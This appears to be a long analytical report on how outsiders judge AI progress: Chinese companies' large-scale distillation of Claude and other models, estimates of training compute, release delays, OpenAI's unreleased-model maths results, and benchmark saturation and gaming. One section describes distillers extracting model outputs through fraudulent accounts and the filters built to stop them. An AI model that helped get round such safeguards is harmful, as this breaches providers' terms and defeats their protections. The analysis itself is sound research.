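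In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google also reported such activity, though Google didn't name the companies responsible. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that all three American companies judged that it broke their terms of service, which makes it a breach of contract.

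In September Anthropic reported much larger numbers, saying that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. ChinaTalk reports that 151 million of them went to Alibaba, which concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. According to McGuire, the White House has also accused Moonshot of using banned American chips in Thailand and data taken illicitly from American developers to train Kimi K3.

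China has publicly rejected the claims and promised "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to hold back Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. American companies also use it on Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

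Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, suggests that the pattern may arise because independent Chinese developers are short of good data, while those inside large companies can learn from their own customers. Anthropic's February accusations fit this explanation, since all three accused developers were independent. Its September accusations don't, because they involved Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. ByteDance fits better, since its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The reported reasons, according to AI Under Heaven, are fear of the White House and Zhang's view that copying Claude can narrow the gap but will hardly ever let ByteDance overtake.

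### How much data that is

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the amount of data, because an exchange may contain a sentence or a long program. Lambert guessed that each one held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give MiniMax and Moonshot roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens of example answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3, and Lambert thinks it could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. CNAS points out that Epoch AI estimated that R1's example answers came to only 6.4 billion tokens.

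DeepSeek is the company Americans most often associate with distillation, but on Anthropic's evidence it seems to have taken the least from Claude. At Lambert's rate, its 150,000 exchanges are only 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. Some of them asked Claude to grade answers, and Lambert expected the effect on DeepSeek's next model to be negligible. Yet Ho estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, so a small collection can be valuable if it contains the right text.

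Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens at the same rate. The amount of distinct text is probably much smaller, because in long coding sessions a user's program resends most of the earlier conversation to the model with each new message.

### Why it may matter less than the numbers suggest

Lambert still doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese developers. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute because they contain steps the learner would rarely take, so grading them gives it little information about how to improve its own choices. Chinese developers have to pay for the compute for reinforcement learning themselves, and their published research shows that they are good at this work. Researchers have also often found that training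 on a particular stronger model's answers made their own model worse, for reasons they didn't understand.

Distilled answers are most useful at the start of reinforcement learning, when a model can't solve enough problems to earn rewards. A developer can get past that stage without them, as DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero, which began reinforcement learning from a pre-trained model without example solutions. R1-Zero learned to reason well, though its written reasoning was harder to read than R1's. A developer can also have its own model attempt each problem many times and train it on the attempts that pass a check. This takes more compute than distillation but doesn't require access to anyone else's model.

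American developers also train their models on other people's reasoning, which they get by paying experts. Chinese developers could hire experts too, and distillation may be popular mainly because it is cheaper and easier to organise. If so, losing access to American models would raise Chinese developers' costs more than it would reduce their capabilities.

In testimony to the House committee on competition with China, Kyle Chan called the campaigns serious but said they do not fully explain the quality of Chinese models. Chinese researchers publish real innovations, and made up as much as half of those at a leading AI conference in 2022.

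CNAS argues the opposite, based on how the companies behave. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. It would be very surprising for companies in a fiercely competitive market to put so much effort into something that didn't help them. CNAS also takes the weakness of China's data industry as a sign that Chinese developers get expert data elsewhere.

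This is good evidence that distillation is worth its price, but it doesn't show that distillation puts a developer six months ahead of where it would otherwise be. A few hundred billion tokens cost little compared with a cluster of chips, so even a small improvement would justify buying the tokens. Lambert describes access to a stronger model as a way to get more compute without buying chips, which appeals to companies with more money than they can spend on hardware.

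The models' behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. Some Chinese models resemble American ones in measurable ways and occasionally call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, but the web contains a lot of text from both, so a model can learn to do this in pre-training. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would devoting scarce compute to the skills that customers pay for.

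### What changed when access became harder

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. Both now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect attempts to collect it. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of their attempts and now succeed in under 1 percent, according to ChinaTalk. Anthropic's measures may cost it about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, and it expects attackers to find ways around them.

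Cutting the data by 99 percent need not cut its value by 99 percent. One percent of Alibaba's 1.5 trillion tokens (the low estimate) is still 15 billion, several times what Ho thinks a developer needs to distil R1. The quality of the data may matter more than the quantity. Without the model's reasoning, a developer gets the answer to a mathematics problem but not the method. But in coding, the finished program is useful training material, and automatic tests can show whether it works. The new safeguards should therefore slow progress in mathematics and science more than in software, where ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have gained most from American models.

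Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that Chinese models' lag could grow from 3–6 months to nine months. On the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which averages many benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its method a few weeks earlier in a way that lowered Chinese scores slightly, so part of that difference comes from the new method, and the nine-month figure is a forecast.

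### Evidence that could settle it

If distillation closes half of what would otherwise be a 13-month gap and the safeguards hold, Chinese models should gradually fall about six months further behind. If Lambert is right, the gap should hardly change. Nobody can tell yet which prediction is right. Even a country that stopped improving would keep the models it had, so the backward-looking gap can't grow by more than one month per month, and a gap of seven months in October 2026 could not reach 13 before April 2027. Chinese developers will also keep training on data they had already collected for some months after the cut-off.

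The new American rule on renting chips makes the test harder because it took effect in November, within weeks of the safeguards. A wider gap in 2027 could come from the loss of either chips or data, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer chips. Outsiders could compare developers that the two changes affected differently. ByteDance gave up distilling other companies' models but rents many chips abroad, and DeepSeek is moving its work to Huawei chips. If ByteDance keeps pace with Chinese rivals that went on distilling, the practice was probably worth less than the Institute for Progress estimated. The comparison would be imperfect, because ByteDance has more money and customer data than most of those rivals.

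A developer could measure the benefit of distillation more clearly by training the same model twice, once with a stronger model's outputs and once without them. CNAS notes that a test at the scale of today's leading models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that outsiders lack the Chinese developers' base models and data. Smaller experiments at several sizes would be affordable and could show whether the benefit shrinks as models grow, but they would reveal less about the long coding tasks that now interest distillers most.

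Washington would also need to know how much of their lead American developers would lose by slowing down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States. The American sources include distillation, smuggled chips, purchased RL environments, espionage, and the use of American models to do research. If American progress slowed, the home-grown part would continue at its own speed, while much of the rest would slow too. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could therefore slow down and lose less of its lead than a seven-month gap suggests. That conclusion depends on the estimate that distillation is worth about six months, which in turn depends on the uncertain rate of software progress.

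## Can outsiders work out what went into a model?

Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it. Claims about who trains models most efficiently, such as the claim that DeepSeek-R1 needed a tenth of o1's compute, depend on these estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's database of models, describes three methods. Researchers can count the operations used in training, multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, or compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know. Some outsiders also guess a model's size from its price and speed.

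### Counting operations and counting chips

Counting is the most reliable method, but it works only if the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training text, which go into the compute formula. The chip method uses a different one:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

OpenAI, for example, reported training an image generator called iGPT-L for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning one of Nvidia's V100 chips for 2,500 days or 2,500 of them for one day. A V100 can perform 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Epoch AI finds that large runs usually reach 30 to 50 percent utilisation. At 30 percent, the iGPT-L run comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

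Estimates of training compute depend heavily on utilisation, the share of the chips' full capacity that is actually used. Epoch AI counts about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for training the first transformer, which Google researchers built in 2017. Google's paper gives 2.3 × 10¹⁹ because it multiplies the running time of the eight chips by their full capacity. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a utilisation of 30 percent, which someone who knew only the chips and the training time would have had to guess.

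Epoch AI rates each estimate of training compute by how far off it could be. It expects nine in ten of its "confident" estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about OpenAI's chips and training time. For a speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP, that range runs from 3 × 10²³, about as much as GPT-3 used, to 3 × 10²⁶.

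### How the errors multiply

In April 2026, just before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that Anthropic had trained the model with about 10²⁷ FLOP. Greenblatt later lowered the guess to about 5 × 10²⁶, assuming that Anthropic used a third of the roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in an Amazon data centre for three months at 30 percent utilisation. A commenter on the post assumed 300,000 chips at 40 percent utilisation for the same three months and got 1.3 × 10²⁷, about two and a half times Greenblatt's lower figure.

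Neither of them knew how many chips Anthropic used, or for how long. The table shows the effect of setting each input to a low or a high value that an outsider could reasonably defend. It uses Trainium2's peak speed of 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 400,000 | 4 |
| Training time | 2 months | 4 months | 2 |
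| Utilisation | 25 percent | 45 percent | 1.8 |
| Training compute | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 14 |

The three ratios multiply to about 14, although no single range looks very wide. All three inputs are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest values together, however. If each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value and the errors are unrelated, the range for the result is narrower:

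combined ratio = e^√((ln 4)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.8)²) ≈ 5

This gives roughly 3 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a range that includes both guesses above. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the number of chips. Knowing it exactly would narrow the range from fivefold to about 2.5-fold, while knowing the utilisation exactly would narrow it only to about 4.7-fold.

The calculation doesn't account for an error in an assumption that everyone shared. Trainium2 performs about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so if Anthropic trained in 16-bit arithmetic rather than 8-bit, the whole range falls by about half. Epoch AI counts both kinds of operation equally, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can roughly double its FLOP count without buying more chips.

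### Price, speed and scores

To write one token for a user, a server has to read all of the model's active parameters from memory. Eight H100s together can read about 27 trillion bytes per second. If each parameter takes one byte, a model with 300 billion active parameters can write at most about 90 tokens per second for one user. If a user receives 150 per second, the model may be smaller, or the developer may be using faster chips or having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check at once.

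Prices are even less direct evidence. Anthropic charged $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview and $25 for its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, takes this as some evidence that Mythos was about five times larger. But a price also includes profit, and Anthropic could charge more in 2026 because chips were scarce. Training compute also depends on how much text the developer uses. A model with five times the active parameters takes five times the compute to train on the same amount of text, and 25 times the compute to train on five times as much.

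Two commenters on Greenblatt's post gave very different estimates of GPT-5's size. One put it at 300 to 900 billion total parameters, reasoning that OpenAI had to be able to run the model on older servers with limited memory. The other thought 2 trillion was more likely, partly because Nvidia's chief executive had shown a slide about a model of that size.

To estimate a new model's compute from its benchmark scores, Epoch AI collects models with known compute and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the new model's score and combines the results. For leading models from 2024, Epoch AI used only reference models roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 or more so. The method works if the new model's software is about as efficient as that of the reference models, but it overestimates compute if the software is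 better. Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to leave these estimates out when they study how scores depend on compute.

Even well-informed observers can be far off when they estimate a model's training compute. In early 2025 Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who writes about AI, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic then told him that this was wrong and that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million would buy 15 million chip-hours. On H100s at 30 percent utilisation, that would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixth of Mollick's figure.

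### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek published far more about its V3 model than American developers do about theirs. In its December 2024 report, the company said it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 57 days, or 2.79 million chip-hours in total. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of $5.58 million.

Outsiders could check that the chip-hours were plausible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the compute formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips could have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time at full speed on 16-bit numbers, so utilisation was 33 percent, which is normal for a large run. All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, but they are consistent with one another.

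DeepSeek's reported training cost covers only the final run, and its report says that earlier research and trial runs are excluded. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took between about 10 and 23 percent of research compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its research compute cost $25 million to $58 million. Salaries would add to that. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which counts staff and experiments as well as the training run, found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. DeepSeek also owned its chips, so it had to pay for them up front. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

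The figure attracted little attention outside the industry until 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built from V3. R1 came close to o1 on many tests, and DeepSeek's app soon reached the top of Apple's American download chart. People began to quote V3's cost as if it were R1's, and to compare it with American companies' total spending on AI. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, cutting its value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss in American stock market history, as 80,000 Hours recounts.

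DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 was weak evidence for investors' fear that developers would need far fewer chips than expected. The figure had been public for a month before the alarm, and Nvidia's shares had risen slightly in that time, so R1's abilities and popularity caused the alarm as much as the figure did. The fair comparison is with the cost of a single American training run. If Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $30 million to train, V3 cost about a fifth as much and was less capable. Software was already becoming several times more efficient each year, so a cheaper run was what one would expect from a developer that was catching up. DeepSeek later put the additional training for R1 at only $294,000, but that figure also leaves out the research behind the model.

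### The tenfold gap between o1 and R1

Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. It states both figures with the same precision, but the evidence for R1 is much better. R1 started from V3, whose pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, calculated from its published size and training data. That leaves about 0.7 × 10²⁴ for everything after pre-training. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported would pay for 147,000 chip-hours, or about 0.17 × 10²⁴ FLOP at V3's utilisation. If so, Epoch AI's estimate for the later stages was about four times too high, but correcting it lowers R1's total only to about 3.5 × 10²⁴.

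OpenAI has not published o1's size or training data. Epoch AI calls its estimate of o1's training compute a "speculative guesstimate". Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for the reasoning training, so the figure is effectively an estimate for GPT-4o. If it belongs in Epoch's "speculative" category, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of R1's total, to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

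The top of that range is very unlikely, given what is known about OpenAI's chips. At 30 percent utilisation, 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken four months on all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2024, and GPT-4o came out in May of that year, when OpenAI had fewer chips. The bottom of the range is harder to rule out.

The estimate for GPT-4o probably came from its benchmark scores, the method Epoch AI used for leading models of 2024 when it knew little else about them. If so, the tenfold gap partly follows from the method, because comparing GPT-4o with models about as efficient as Llama 3 assumes that OpenAI's software was no better than Meta's. If OpenAI's software was three times as efficient, GPT-4o needed only a third as much compute, and the gap between o1 and R1 shrinks to about threefold. The comparison therefore can't show how much more efficient DeepSeek was than OpenAI, although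 people often quote it for that purpose.

### Explaining the jump at Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after it released Opus 4.6. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety, uses Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by Forecasting AI Futures, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year, so an eight-point gain would normally have taken about six months.

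Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ FLOP soon became part of the explanation for this jump. But he based it on Anthropic's supply of chips, before anyone outside the company had seen the scores, so the scores don't confirm it. Forecasting AI Futures notes that 10²⁷ is roughly what the long-run trend in the largest training runs predicts for 2026. A run of that size would have been ordinary for the industry, though it might still have been unusually large for Anthropic. Anthropic has not published the compute for Opus 4.6 either, so even an exact figure for Mythos Preview would not show outsiders how much compute had grown between the two models.

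Mythos Preview's higher price supports the idea that it is a larger model. So does Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview at the same price as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview was nearly six points above it. If new methods had improved all of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 should have gained too. This evidence is not conclusive, because an improvement in pre-training would not have helped Opus 4.7 if Anthropic had built it on an older base model.

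Anthropic gave a different explanation. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, but it kept the details secret because rivals could use them. Its account is the best evidence for better algorithms or data, but outsiders can't check it. It also doesn't rule out a larger training run, since a research advance may have made a larger run worthwhile.

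AI models may also have sped up Anthropic's research, but Todd doubts that they explain this jump. The models available while Anthropic was building Mythos Preview were weaker, and Greenblatt estimates that AI tools at the time made engineers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025. Both changes may be part of the same acceleration, with Anthropic getting the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

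The jump may also be smaller than it looks. Anthropic found that its trend had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on which earlier model it took as the turning point. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, so the margin of error on its score was large. According to Todd, outside estimates put the model roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, though, puts it about seven months ahead of trend in hacking skills.

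Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, with Anthropic catching up after a slow period, and an unusually large training run. Later, in November, METR, which had seen Anthropic's internal data, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That finding covers a whole year of models, so an unusually large run could still explain Mythos Preview.

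### One score, several unknowns

The eight points can't settle the argument, because a score depends on effective compute, not just training compute. Eight points were just over half a year of Anthropic's usual progress. That is a 3.6-fold increase in effective compute if it normally grows 12-fold a year, or a 6.7-fold increase if it grows 40-fold. If the true increase was fivefold, Anthropic would have got the same score with five times the training compute and unchanged software, with the same compute and software five times as efficient, or by slightly more than doubling both compute and software efficiency.

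Better data could account for part of any software gain. Extra benchmarks don't help much in separating the causes, since each one measures the combined effect of compute, data and algorithms. They can provide hints, such as unusually strong coding scores from a developer that bought many coding tasks, but a larger model may also do unusually well at coding.

Developers have recently begun to publish their pre-training loss, which removes part of the problem. OpenAI released its record first, and Anthropic followed in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, notes that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A sharp fall in loss between two models would therefore show that pre-training had improved, whatever training followed.

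Pre-training loss reflects the combined effects of compute, text and algorithms. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger runs or better methods could have caused the change, but so could more code in the training data, because OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase. If OpenAI published the compute used for two or more of the models it measured, outsiders could estimate how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better software.

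## What do released models and public tests fail to show?

Outsiders can rarely find out what went into a model, but they can test what it does once it is on sale. These tests are an imperfect guide to what the developer can do, because its best model is often unreleased and scores depend on how hard the test is and how the tester runs it. Some of these problems make developers look less capable than they are, and others make them look more capable.

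### The wait before release

After pre-training, a developer still has to do post-training, check the model for dangerous abilities and find enough chips to serve customers. It may then hold the model back for other reasons. Outsiders know the rough dates of these stages in a few cases.

| Model | Inside the company | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pre-training finished around August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
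| o1 | An early version, known as Q*, existed by November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training took place between about January and April 2024 | June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | An internal version had solved ten open mathematics problems by 1 August 2026 | Early September 2026 | At least 1 month |

The figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from Buck's Redwood Research post, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from an online discussion, *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues*. Anthropic's chief executive had said only that the model was trained nine to 12 months earlier, and did not make clear which of its two versions he meant.

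The gaps measure different things. OpenAI spent much of GPT-4's seven-month gap on post-training and safety work, so the finished model existed for less time than that. The ten-month gap for o1 starts from an early version of the method.

Buck estimated that the inside knowledge from a job at a leading AI developer is about as useful as being able to see 2.5 months into the future. This was close to the median estimate of the company staff Buck had asked. It covers everything an employee might learn that matters for AI safety, including training methods and how managers react to problems. Employees learn little about what rival companies are hiding. Buck thinks that employees are now barely ahead of the public in what they know about capabilities alone.

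A shorter release delay can still hide a lot of progress when models are improving quickly. At the pace of the time, GPT-4's seven-month delay corresponded to about 3.5 points on the Capabilities Index, while a 2.5-month delay now corresponds to about 3.

Developers also publish results from models that nobody outside can use. Anthropic released its test results for Mythos Preview one month after it began using the model internally. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company began training a new model on 28 August. By 5 September the model had solved a problem about the equations of fluid motion that mathematicians had worked on for some 90 years. OpenAI announced the proof three days later, while the model was still in training, and described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Outsiders therefore learned about the new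 model 11 days after its training began, but they could use only Astra.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* links that model to the fluid-motion proof. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes companion arguments or alternative proofs. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family counts as one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9 percent of them. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts. None of the three had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, though many of the others did.

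Some of the results settled or transformed famous questions. One is how long it takes to multiply two square tables of numbers with *n* rows, which takes up most of the compute in AI. For very large tables, the number of steps now grows no faster than about *n*^2.25, compared with *n*^2.37 before, though nobody has yet found a practical case where the new method is faster. Another is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was then still open. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich had expected at most a modest widening of the region that earlier proofs covered, and called the result worthy of an instant Fields Medal.

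Before the October release, a careful outsider could have predicted a large batch of proofs, but not how deep the best of them would be. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, reported that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems using tokens worth about $2,000 in total at the prices of Sol, a cheaper public model. In September OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but didn't name them, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Days before the October release, Meta said its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

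The release also didn't show how much better the internal model was than the public ones, because few people had run public models on thousands of open problems. After the August results, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the same ten problems to the public model Claude Fable. It solved about half of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Gary Marcus, in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, took this as a sign that OpenAI's real advance might have been finding which problems suit this kind of search.

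Alpöge's test is hard to interpret because it used only problems that Astra had already solved. Suppose two equally good models each solve a hard problem half the time. If the first model tries 20 problems, it solves about ten, and if the second then tries those ten, it solves about five. The second looks half as good only because the test was limited to problems the first had solved. So the result may understate Fable's ability compared with Astra's. But it overstates how often Fable would solve an open problem picked at random, since Astra had already shown that the problems in the test could be solved.

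A fairer comparison came in February 2026, when mathematicians launched First Proof, a challenge made up of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. The best public models proved two in the organisers' trials beforehand, and outside teams who linked several public models together added one more. Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight between them. OpenAI used an internal model, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Part of the gap may also come from the companies spending more compute on each problem.

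The October release gave outsiders a minimum for what the model can do. Anyone can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, but they can't check how OpenAI obtained it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat the claim that a single agent solved most problems from one prompt as unverified until others can use the model. OpenAI reported that the average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which outsiders can't convert into FLOP without knowing how many chips an hour of Pro uses. The release included nothing about the compute, data or methods used to produce the model.

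### Tests that run out of hard questions

Public benchmarks gave little warning because the best models were already scoring close to the maximum. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In late 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of its 48 problems in one run, or 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Less than a year later, and a month before the manuscripts came out, GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent, according to The Insider's Russian article *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. A far stronger model could have scored at most two percentage points higher.

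Near the top of their range, benchmarks make the best models look closer together than they are, because each further percentage point takes a larger gain in capability. Under the formula behind the Capabilities Index, going from 50 to 51 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, like the original ARC-AGI puzzles, takes an increase of about 0.2 points in capability. Going from 98 to 99 percent takes about 3.3 points, or nearly three months of progress at the recent rate. News reports have given Astra's score on a newer version, ARC-AGI-3, as both 99.9 and 98.6 percent. If the new version has the same slope, those scores differ by nearly 13 points of capability, or most of a year's progress.

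Mistakes in a benchmark affect scores near the top most, and they usually make models look worse, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of the FrontierMath problems. The benchmark's Tier 4 now has 43 problems, so a model that scores 98 percent has missed one, and an error in that problem could be the reason.

### METR's task lengths

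METR's time horizon was meant to avoid this ceiling, since tasks can always get longer. METR asks human experts to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to its success rate, which can be written like this:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. To find *h* reliably, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than *h*, including some that the model usually fails.

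Suppose the longest tasks in the set take 16 hours, there are five of them, and β is 1. A model that solves three of the five has a time horizon of 24 hours. Solving four gives 64 hours, and solving all five gives no upper limit. METR fits the curve to every task, so a single result matters less than in this example, but the problem is the same. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR struggled to put an upper limit on its ability, according to Understanding AI.

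METR increased its set of test tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), but by the next month the larger set was nearly saturated (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). In May METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR also can't test every model, because each evaluation takes at least a week or two. In May it had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

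Forecasts based on released models have also been too low. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, a researcher who has since joined METR predicted AI's software abilities for the end of the year. By February the forecasts already seemed much too conservative, the researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

The measure can also make models look more useful than they are. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. Most real work is messier, and METR found that models do worse on messy tasks. Its human experts start with little background knowledge, like new employees. A professional who knows the project would finish faster, perhaps doing a "two-hour" task in one hour. A model may still fail at tasks shorter than its time horizon. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes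 and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Training towards the test

Developers know which tests customers and journalists follow, and choosing training data with those tests in mind pushes scores up. The online post *How to game the METR plot* points out that one version of METR's test had only six tasks that took between two and four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, so a developer could have raised its model's time horizon by training it on similar contests, without making it better at other long tasks.

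Keeping some test questions secret can help show whether a model was trained on the answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems, five of them from the secret set. It therefore solved 25 percent of the secret problems and 11 percent of those OpenAI could see, whereas training on the answers would be expected to produce the opposite pattern. Eight problems are too few to prove much, but the results give no reason to suspect cheating.

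Entirely private benchmarks are a stronger check. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the lead of closed models over open-weight ones by almost a factor of two. If the same held for Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month average lag, the real lag would be closer to eight months. But private tests can also overstate the gap, because testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which may run them less well.

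### Tools, compute and settings

A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and on how much compute the tester lets it use. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25 percent on FrontierMath. The released version scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons: OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, it allowed more compute at answering time, or the problems differed, since OpenAI used 180 and Epoch AI 290. An outside test with a basic scaffold and little compute can therefore understate what the developer can get from a model, and customers may get less from it than the developer's own scores suggest.

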